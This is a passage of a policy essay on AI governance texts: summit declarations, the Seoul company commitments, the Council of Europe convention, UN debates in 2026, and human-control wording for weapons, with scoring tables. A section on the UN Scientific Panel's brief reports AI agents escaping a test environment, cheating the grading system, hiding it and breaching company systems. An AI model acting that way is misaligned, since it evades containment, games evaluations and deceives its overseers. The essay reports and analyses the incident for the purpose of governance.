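|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Throughout | Twice, as a risk | Twice | Six times | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | In the title | Absent | Present | In the title | 10 countries and the EU |
| Paris, 2025 | One short passage | Absent | Present | In the title | About 60 countries and organizations |
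| New Delhi, 2026 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | 87 countries and two organizations |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Present | In the title | Absent | Absent | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | In the title | As a risk | Absent | Absent | Nine countries and nine companies |

Entman's warning about counting words applies to the New Delhi text, which lacks the word "inclusive" even though inclusion is its main subject. Far more countries signed it than any of the other declarations. The disappearance of "safety" and "control" is more significant, because the text doesn't express those ideas in other words. Its section on secure and trusted AI does not mention dangerous abilities, and the closest it comes to a safeguard is a reference to "industry-led voluntary measures".

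More governments signed as the texts asked for less, as one would expect if signing commits a government to little. Invitations explain some of the growth, since Britain deliberately kept Bletchley small and India wanted a large gathering. But attendance does not easily explain why Trump's administration refused the Paris text and then signed the New Delhi one a year later, without giving up its language of dominance or its objection to international control.

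### What companies promised in Seoul

The firmest result of the summits came from companies. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul and four more joined later. Each made roughly the following promises:

1. It would assess the risks of its most advanced models before releasing them and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, taking advice from outsiders such as its home government.
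3. It would explain how it planned to keep risks below those thresholds. If it could not, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
4. It would publish all this in a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025.

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework, according to METR, an American research group that evaluates AI models. The twelve included all the leading American developers. Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practice from all twelve would have scored only 52 percent. Most frameworks did not set a numerical limit for acceptable risk or specify which model abilities would make the company pause development.

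The low grades partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their standards. But the two missing items are close to what the companies promised in Seoul. If a developer never says precisely what it would consider intolerable, outsiders will have trouble proving that it broke its promise.

The commitments also depend on follow-up, but nobody is responsible for investigating breaches of those made in Seoul. OpenAI signed there, and its promise to assess risks during training covers the period in 2026 when its agents got loose. The formal questions to OpenAI came from the EU's AI Office, which acts under a statute.

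### How the G7 and G20 Research Groups keep score

Two groups based at the University of Toronto try to measure whether governments keep their summit promises. The G7 Research Group follows seven large democracies and the European Union, and the G20 Research Group follows the larger body. Each year they choose some of the commitments that leaders made, including some on AI, and look for evidence of what each member did before the next summit. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. The analysts average the members' scores and convert the average, s, to a percentage:

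compliance = 50 × (s + 1)

Suppose the G7 promises to promote safety testing, and five of its eight members (counting the EU) comply fully and three partly. Full compliance scores 1, partial compliance 0 and non-compliance −1, so the average is 5/8, or 0.625, which converts to a compliance score of about 81 percent. If all eight had complied only partly, the score would be 50 percent, which could look like failure even though every member had done something.

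The groups' compliance scores across all subjects are often above 70 percent, which is evidence that summit promises are not worthless. But it is weaker evidence than it seems, especially for AI. Leaders choose the words they will later be judged by, and a promise to "advance discussions" is easy to keep. Members also get credit for things they would have done anyway. The EU would score well on almost any pledge about AI risk because of the AI Act, which it had proposed before most of those pledges existed. The scores also don't measure outcomes. A member may get +1 for opening a testing institute, even if the institute never gets access to a frontier model.

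How well a government keeps a pledge is therefore a separate question from how firm the pledge is. A government can score 100 percent for compliance with a pledge that would get 0 on the commitment scale, and a government that enforces a binding law badly may look worse than one that promised very little.

### The convention that binds

The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organization separate from the EU, wrote the only text in this group meant to be legally binding. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in September 2024. The United States (then under Biden), Britain and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan signed in February 2025.

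Article 7 requires each state to have measures that respect "human dignity and individual autonomy" wherever people develop or use AI. The official explanatory report warns against reducing people to data points, and against presenting AI systems as human in ways that interfere with human dignity. This is stewardship language, but the second warning fits badly with describing AI as a partner. Japan signed anyway, which is further evidence that its government means something modest by "partner".

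States that join must let people find out about and challenge decisions in which AI significantly affected their human rights. They must have rules for identifying and reducing risks, including testing systems before first use where appropriate. They must also set up an effective way to supervise compliance, and consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or ban.

The convention has large exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but each state can choose whether to apply the same duties to other companies or deal with them through "other appropriate measures". A government that prefers voluntary arrangements might argue that they qualify as such measures.

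The research exemption is narrower than those in European and Chinese law. It does not cover tests that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test in which agents escaped and reached people's private data would probably fall within the convention.

The convention takes effect once five signatories, at least three of them Council of Europe members, have ratified it. None had done so in the first year. Once in force, it will bind only the states that ratify it, and a conference of those states will review their reports. It has no court or international regulator of its own.

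### The General Assembly and the Call for Control

World leaders gathered in New York in the week of 21 September 2026 with the summer's incidents fresh in mind. On the Monday, Finland and Norway launched a declaration that the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives in full. Its central sentence is "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control". The EU's technology commissioner repeated it word for word the following month. This is human primacy of the plainest kind, and the leaders backed it with three requests:

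- They asked companies for transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators.
- They asked governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents, and for help so that every region has access to scientific expertise.
- They asked members of the United Nations to explore a new institution that could set standards, verify compliance and call states together when models cross certain thresholds of ability.

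The first request is odd because companies can drop any testing requirement they set for themselves. The leaders who signed could make testing mandatory by passing laws, and only those in the European Union were already covered by such a law.

The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Kazakhstan were on the original list, but those of Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea were not. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) put the number of countries at 26 by the Friday, still without the United States or China. China's absence is more surprising, because it did not sign even though its own Global AI Governance Initiative contains almost the same sentence about human control. Chinese leaders may not want foreign evaluators to examine Chinese models, or may not want to join a text that others wrote.

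In his farewell address to the Assembly on the Tuesday, Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). This went further than the summit texts, because pacing implies that somebody may have to slow down. *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (Global Times, 2026) reported that he also proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight. He could not create such a framework without the member states, and he was about to leave office.

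President Macron wanted every region to have its own computing power and models, and said that "we must build the capacity to audit these models" instead of depending on a few private companies. His argument for auditing was about national independence as well as oversight. He said France intended to compete in building frontier models, and a country that can inspect foreign systems depends less on the firms that sell them. President Lula of Brazil complained that technology companies were promoting a race without ethical limits and bypassing the United Nations. President Lee of South Korea worried more that the benefits would be shared unequally and promised to host a global AI hub, while President Trump rejected any international scheme.

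### The Security Council hears from the companies

The Security Council had discussed AI before, in meetings that Britain convened in July 2023 and the United States in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). France called the session of 23 September 2026, the first to deal specifically with the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, briefed the ambassadors.

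Bengio was the bluntest, saying that the agents "took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He rejected the companies' argument that competition keeps them from slowing down: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He called for governments to license frontier AI, while the executives asked for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

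Bengio is right that companies choose to race, but a company that slowed down alone might fall behind. The companies' position would be more convincing if they asked for rules that bound all of them at once. Common testing standards would be only a partial solution.

The Council held a briefing and made no decisions. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that the United States rejected international controls and China called for shared governance. Because either country can veto a resolution, the Council had little chance of going further.

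### What the Scientific Panel found

Much of that week's alarm rested on evidence from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the Panel, which is meant to inform governments without telling them what to do. On 21 September it published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, about the break-in at Hugging Face.

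Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training AI agents and testing their hacking skills in an environment meant to isolate them. The agents got around network restrictions. They communicated between test runs that should have been separate, cheated the grading system and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No person directed the individual steps. Hugging Face's reconstruction lists about 17,600 actions over five days, according to Stanciuc.

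The Panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio names three conditions that could lead to it: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that lets the system do so. He said all three had now come together outside a laboratory. In this case, the goal was apparently to succeed at the tests by any means that worked, the ability was skill at hacking, and the environment was a test network with security holes.

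The experts' immediate lesson is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity. Their more serious one is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. If so, better security may not be enough, because a sufficiently capable agent could understand a safeguard and plan around it.

The brief draws limited conclusions from this evidence. People stopped the agents, so the incident was not a lasting loss of control. The experts do not estimate how likely or how soon a severe case might be, and they do not treat that uncertainty as reassurance. The press release makes a stronger claim, that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling". The incident and similar ones at Anthropic and elsewhere support the claim that safeguards failed at several leading companies. They are weaker evidence that the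 traditional approach cannot work, since OpenAI does not seem to have applied it very well.

The brief reviews practices in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, as options for governments, but makes no recommendations. It also gives a good reason for sharing information across borders, which is that no single company or country sees enough incidents to notice every pattern.

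### A misaligned model or a careless company?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Panel asked the wrong question and that the system did what OpenAI built it to do. They argue that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, takes away the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces its rules weakly. In their view, saying that agents "cheat" or make a "sacrifice" for their group shifts the blame from the company to its product. They would rely on corporate liability, which gives companies a reason to be careful and does not depend on disputed predictions of catastrophe.

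Their criticism of the language is fair. The brief includes a disclaimer that words like "goal" and "cheat" are only shorthand, but it also describes agents as willingly taking risks for one another. Still, the two sides disagree less than the critics suggest. The Panel's definition of loss of control requires only that people cannot reliably stop a machine, so a system can meet it even if it has no motives and does exactly what its training rewarded.

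The disagreement is about whether careful companies could prevent such incidents. If good isolation is enough, liability should work well, because a company that expects to pay for the damage will isolate its models better. If models become better at finding flaws in their isolation than engineers are at fixing them, companies may be unable to keep control however much liability motivates them to, though it could still deter them from building such systems at all. The Panel raises further problems, including how to prove causation and what happens when the losses are too large for one firm to pay.

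A court in California may soon address some of this, because a public interest law group has sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging that the company knew its agents were running without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Existing duties to report incidents are less dependable. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident but may not cover future ones.

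The Future of Life Institute, an American organization that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, found the week's calls welcome but insufficient. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, listed four things that every country should impose immediately:

1. Licences that oblige companies to guarantee, before development and again before release, that a system is safe and controllable.
2. Liability for companies, with criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm.
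3. A halt to the most dangerous work, in particular on AI that improves itself.
4. Exclusion from the market for companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

All four would be binding duties, at level 3 or 4 of the scale, and the declarations contain nothing comparable. The EU already has something like the fourth in the Commission's power to withdraw a model. The first requires a guarantee that nobody yet knows how to give, as the British institute's directors told Burnham, so a regulator that insisted on it would have to refuse licences for the most advanced models until somebody found out how. Aguirre would probably be content with that result, but governments that have promised their voters growth from AI would not, which helps explain why no leader at the United Nations offered such a licence.

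### Two declarations in November

Macron tried again on 9 November, at the opening of the Paris Peace Forum. The Élysée published the text as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government published it as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch version lists nine countries as signatories, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

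The most important promise comes from the companies, which commit to having mechanisms that can shut down "model operations within their control, including during training and internal use". None of the four summit declarations had called for this, and it covers the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped. But "within their control" excludes copies that other people have downloaded, and perhaps also an agent that has already moved to somebody else's computers, where a shutdown would be most needed.

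The promise on testing is weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". A company could easily use these qualifications to refuse an evaluator it disliked. The signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognized, which requires much more of them in France than in a country without such standards. The text sets no common limit on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that it lacks teeth.

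A week later the United States did sign a declaration, which aims to stop the unauthorized transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the other signatories as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The American government therefore signs joint declarations that protect its lead or require nothing of it, and avoids those that might constrain its companies. Britain and Japan signed both the Paris and San Francisco declarations within about a week, and evidently saw no conflict between controlling AI and guarding it from rivals.

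### Scores for the texts

These scores are for the texts alone, not for everything that the signatories have done.

| Text | Control | Evaluation | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
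| Paris Call, November 2026 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Council of Europe convention, where in force | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The Call for Control gets its two points under the generous rule for specific requests. Despite its title, it gets 0 for control because none of its three requests is for a way to stop a system. The convention also gets 0 for control because it requires states to consider bans but does not require anyone to build a system that people can switch off. A coder who read its general duty of oversight as including human intervention would give it 3.

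Bletchley's row of zeros understates what the summit achieved. Sunak used it to announce the British institute, companies used it to accept testing, and it began the series that led to the Seoul commitments. Those commitments are the only text in the table that changed a country's score. Britain's 1 for control and South Korea's 1 for control of the largest models are both based on them. Governments elsewhere got their higher scores from their own statutes, which differ greatly even among the countries whose leaders signed the Call for Control.

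## Human control over weapons

American and Chinese officials disagree about most of AI policy, but they say in nearly the same words that humans should stay in control of weapons. Most other governments say so too. Weapons are a good test of human primacy wording because governments' commitments can differ even though the wording hardly varies. Governments have also had to make these commitments separately from broader AI rules, since the AI laws of the European Union and South Korea exclude military systems and the Council of Europe's convention excludes national defence.

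### What each phrase permits

An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that can identify, select and attack targets without a human authorizing each attack, as in The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist*. Officials and campaigners use several phrases for the human role, some of which leave much more to the machine than others.

A weapon has a "human in the loop" if a person approves each target, and a "human on the loop" if a person watches the weapon and can stop it. The terms mean much the same in Japan's AI plan. Some ships' missile defences can work with a sailor on the loop, because a sailor could not approve every shot at several incoming missiles.

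US policy uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Congressional Research Service explains in its primer on the policy that this means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander can therefore exercise that judgment before launch and let the weapon select individual targets.

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Many governments that want a treaty now prefer it, as does the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war. The ICRC warned in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, that states must act now to preserve such control. The phrase has no agreed definition. Campaigners generally mean that a person understands the weapon and its surroundings well enough to foresee what it will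 do, has time to decide, can step in, and can be held responsible. A soldier who approves each target after a glance at a screen is in the loop but would not have meaningful control in this sense.

Suppose an army wants a drone to spend an hour searching a square of desert ten kilometres across and destroy any missile launchers it finds. The drone has no radio link after launch.

| Phrase | What a person must do | May the army use the drone? |
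|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve each target | No |
| Human on the loop | Watch the drone and stop it if necessary | No, because nobody can reach it |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Decide where, when and why to use it | Probably, after an official review |
| Meaningful human control | Foresee and limit its effects, and be able to step in | Disputed |

The last entry is disputed because the ICRC would allow some weapons to choose their own targets if their users strictly limited the type of target, the area and the time. The missing radio link counts against the drone, although it is limited to one hour in an empty desert.

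### The American directive

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive bans no type of weapon. It sets out a procedure for new autonomous weapons:

1. The designers must let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, and the weapon must pass realistic tests.
2. Before formal development begins, three senior officials review the proposal.
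3. Before the armed forces use the weapon, a similar panel reviews it again.
4. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive either review if the military need is urgent.

Some weapons skip the reviews, including supervised systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles.

The directive is an internal order, so a defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, although a 2023 statute requires him to report any change. The Pentagon was still using the 2023 version in February 2026, when it signed a contract with OpenAI that cited it. According to the extract OpenAI published, the company's systems may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". The directive requires judgement rather than control, so this restriction may exclude very little. The Pentagon had just broken with Anthropic, partly because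 that company would not let its models run fully autonomous weapons. Officials said they had no plans to use the models that way, but they objected to a supplier limiting lawful uses. That is a reasonable worry for an army, but officials still turned down a firmer limit than their own policy provides.

### Nuclear weapons and the Biden–Xi statement

President Biden and President Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. China had not said this before, but the United States, Britain and France had made similar promises in 2022.

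The statement covers only the final decision to launch. A president could order a launch because an AI system mistook a flock of birds for a missile attack, and the order would still comply. The two leaders did not say how either side could check the other's promise. Checking would be very difficult because inspectors would need to see each country's most secret software.

A year later the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, despite their own promises of human control. They were probably objecting to the goal of disarmament rather than to human control itself. The resolution described human control as something to maintain until the world eliminates nuclear weapons, and nuclear powers usually resist texts with that aim. Russia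 also voted against the resolution, but China did not.

### Votes on autonomous weapons

The table gives the main votes since 2023. The 2025 figures are from the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), and the 2023 figures are from an earlier UN record of a committee vote. Human Rights Watch (2024) lists the opponents in 2024.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | Who voted against |
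|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 (committee) | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Military AI, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Argentina, Britain, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

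China abstained in all three votes on autonomous weapons. Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states abstained in 2024, perhaps because they did not want to give up weapons they might need against Russia. Of those six, only Poland abstained again in 2025. In autumn 2026, 163 countries backed the next resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

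These large majorities agreed to rather little. In 2025 the UN General Assembly asked governments, in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, to finish drafting the elements of a possible agreement "with a view to future negotiations". The governments that voted for this did not promise to give up any weapons.

*U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States supported a resolution on military AI in 2024 and opposed a similar one in 2025, when its delegates said that the text risked leading to "centralized control over a critical technology". The Pentagon's directive had not changed between the votes, but the President had, and with him the American attitude to international rules of any kind. The change of vote is therefore better evidence of the government's view of the United Nations than of its view of human control.

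The detailed talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In September 2026, 128 countries in these talks agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, then proposed to start negotiating rules, but their proposal failed at the November conference. Members agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, which Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes as a softened agreement to keep talking. They left open whether any future measures would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

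Decisions under the convention need consensus, so one country can block a measure that more than 160 support elsewhere. Activists blamed Russia and the United States. Supporters of a treaty could leave Geneva and negotiate without them, as governments did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. Such a treaty might shame countries that did not join, but it would not bind the ones with the most advanced weapons.

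Opponents have substantive arguments. They say that the laws of war already apply to every weapon, and that commanders must already do what is feasible to confirm that a target is military. Jamming in Ukraine often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish an attack alone has obvious military value. Verification is also hard, because a software update can turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one. The ICRC accepts that existing law applies but thinks it needs specific limits, and in August 2026 it published a working paper on what a binding treaty should contain (ICRC, 2026). The disagreement is partly about how autonomous weapons will perform. If they distinguish soldiers from civilians better than frightened conscripts do, existing law may be enough. If they fail in ways that their users cannot foresee, a commander could obey the law in good faith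 and still kill people it is meant to protect.

### The weapons that China would ban

China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. This sounds stricter than the American position, but the ban would cover very few weapons. In papers submitted to the Geneva talks in 2018 and 2022, Chinese diplomats listed five characteristics of the weapons they have in mind:

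- They are lethal.
- They operate without human intervention or control throughout the whole task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill and maim regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- They learn from their surroundings and expand their abilities beyond what humans expect.

The ban would cover only weapons with all five features. The desert drone is lethal, acts alone and cannot be recalled, but it would be exempt because it attacks only missile launchers and learns nothing. Few generals would want a weapon that met the definition, since it would be as dangerous to their own troops as to the enemy's, so China would lose almost nothing by accepting the ban. In 2018 it also limited its support to a ban on use, which would leave countries free to develop the weapons.

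In the 2022 paper, Chinese diplomats added a category of "acceptable" autonomous weapons, which people always control and can suspend at any time. The drone does not fit this category either, so it is neither a weapon China would ban nor one it calls acceptable. A ban on every weapon outside the acceptable category would be strict, but China has not proposed one.

### "Joint guardrails"

Trump and Xi discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. In September they agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) dates the agreement to 26 September, with the next session due in November. Six days later, on 2 October, The Star ran the headline *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

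The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump spoke there against global regulation of AI, while Xi asked the two countries to deal with security risks together and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). At a press conference the next day, Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", as quoted by jacquesthibs. Ordoñez (2026) covers the press conference in *Trump holds press conference after meeting with Xi and Putin*.

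The only detail came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes Bessent as saying that super intelligence "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He said this was separate from the competition between the two countries.

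Bessent's account contains two different rules. One requires human involvement in any military decision, which would include a single drone strike. The other bans autonomy in "major" actions, which would leave smaller ones to machines. "Involved" is also a weak word, because it covers both an officer who receives a list of targets and does not object and one who checks every target against new photographs.

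China's official record is short and gives little more detail, as jacquesthibs notes. The headline of the state news agency's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), is about the general relationship. This is a weaker basis than the Lima statement, for which the two governments published matching sentences. There is also reason for caution about American accounts of these meetings, because in September the White House said that the two leaders had agreed on using the term "super intelligence", which was more than China's foreign ministry would confirm. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding on weapons would work.

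Trump's positions are partly consistent. A deal between two presidents creates no international body, so it is compatible with rejecting global rules. It is harder to reconcile with his refusal in October to work with China on safety at all. He may have changed his mind, or he may see a promise about weapons, which constrains him little for now, as different from anything that would affect American companies.

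### Maven, Minab and the final decision

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 tested this vocabulary. American forces used Maven, a targeting system built by the software company Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, suggests targets and helps officers match them with weapons. A person then decides whether to strike. Maven helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

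One strike hit a school in the southern town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek cites press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to a September report in Outlook India. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

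AI may not have caused the mistake, since old information can mislead people too. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because officials had used outdated maps and databases, and no AI system was involved. But faster targeting could make such mistakes more likely to get through, because it leaves less time to check whether the records on a building are still correct.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but each decision could have taken longer because many officers work at once and planners prepare some targets long before a war. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University found in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that about 20 people using Maven in exercises could do the work of a targeting cell of some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If ten officers had been on duty at any moment in Iran and had started from nothing, each would have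 had about 14 minutes per target. With a hundred officers, each would have had more than two hours. The staff savings that make Maven attractive also reduce the time for each decision.

The statement "a human makes the final decision" could therefore be true of every strike that day and still be largely uninformative. The officer who makes that decision sees a target that software and other people have already selected, described and ranked. Experiments on automation bias suggest that even experts in this position often accept wrong suggestions. An officer who trusted an old record would have approved the school as a target for the same reason the system or an analyst had proposed it.

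None of the main promises about human control would clearly have prevented the strike. If an officer approved it, a human was in the loop. Directive 3000.09 and the usual definition of autonomous weapons cover weapons that select targets themselves, not software that recommends targets to people. China's list excludes such software on several counts. The strike would satisfy Bessent's rule because a human was involved. Only meaningful human control, which requires understanding and time, gives grounds for an objection, and governments have not agreed on what it means. A more useful rule for cases like Minab might forbid officers to approve a building as a target without a recent image and a second check for schools and hospitals nearby. The laws of war already require feasible precautions, but they set no minimum time for reviewing a target and no maximum age for intelligence.

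### Scores for control of weapons

These scores are for control only and cover each commitment by itself.

| Commitment | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09, 2012 and 2023 | 2 | An official review before development and use, which the Pentagon can waive |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | 1 | A voluntary promise about each country's own conduct, published by both |
| UN resolutions on autonomous weapons | 0 | Requests for more talks |
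| Geneva agreement, November 2026 | 0 | A date for a possible accord with no agreed content |
| China's proposed ban | 0 | A position in talks that commits China to nothing yet |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | 0 | No published text, and details from one side only |

The directive is the hardest to score. A coder could argue for 3 because orders bind soldiers and officials, but the department that wants the weapons also writes the policy, runs the reviews and grants the waivers. The Geneva agreement gets 0 because, like the Super Intelligence Force, it may end without recommending any limit, though as a dated official process it might otherwise merit a 2. The Trump–Xi understanding would rise to 1 if both governments published the same sentence, as they did after Lima.

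The United States, whose leaders speak most openly of dominance, has made the firmest commitment in the table. Its officials wrote the directive in 2012, long before its leaders began speaking that way, and their successors have kept it under presidents with very different views of AI. Armies have their own reason to want weapons they can control, because a weapon that attacks the wrong target can kill the soldiers who launched it.

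## What studies of many strategies at once have found

Researchers cannot separate the effect of a government's wording from other differences between countries by comparing only a handful of them. Larger samples might make this possible, and some studies have compared dozens of AI strategies at a time. These studies are good evidence of what governments write but much weaker evidence of what they do, because most of the researchers read only the strategies.

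### What 74 strategies contain

The largest of these comparisons is *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, by Benjamin Faveri and Brie Bhasin (August 2026). They looked for an AI strategy from each of 205 states and found that 95 had published one. After excluding those they could not obtain or that were not in English, they had 74 national texts, including older and newer versions of the same country's strategy. They compared these with three regional strategies, from the European Union, the African Union and a group of Nordic and Baltic countries.

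Faveri and Bhasin first read the strategies to build a list of recurring goals, approaches and principles. On a second reading, they marked each item as present or absent in each strategy and copied the supporting passages into a spreadsheet. For example, they marked Spain's 2024 strategy as supporting research partly because it offered training grants in AI. The table pairs some of their counts with the framing each item most resembles.

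| Item | Strategies, out of 74 | Nearest framing |
|---|---|---|
| Support for AI research | 71 | None in particular |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 | Stewardship |
| Building national capacity | 61 | None in particular |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 | National dominance, if the aim is to surpass others |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 | Stewardship |
| National security as a goal | 15 | National dominance, in some cases |
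| People's power to override or stop AI | Not coded | Human primacy |
| Living or working alongside AI | Not coded | Coexistence |

The last two rows limit what the study can show about framing. The list includes "human-centric" AI, which can mean almost anything from better public services to a right to appeal. The 59 would-be leaders also vary in ambition. Kenya, for example, wants to be Africa's leading AI hub, a much more modest goal than global dominance.

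Ethics appears in three times as many strategies as human rights goals. Fewer than 35 strategies mention human dignity or diversity among their principles, and fewer than 30 encourage public consultation or concentrate on legislation. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", in which a government adopts ethical language without acting on it. The counts are grounds for suspecting this but not proof, since a government may leave human rights out of its AI goals because its constitution and privacy laws already protect them. Similarly, the researchers suggest that the figure for national security is low because governments often deal with security in separate defence documents.

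Marking items as present or absent also gives a passing phrase the same weight as a whole chapter, which is close to the word counting that Entman warned against. Faveri and Bhasin do not report whether a second coder would have reached the same results. They say they excluded 11 strategies because of language, but their list marks 20 countries' strategies as in other languages, including those of Chile, Indonesia and Taiwan.

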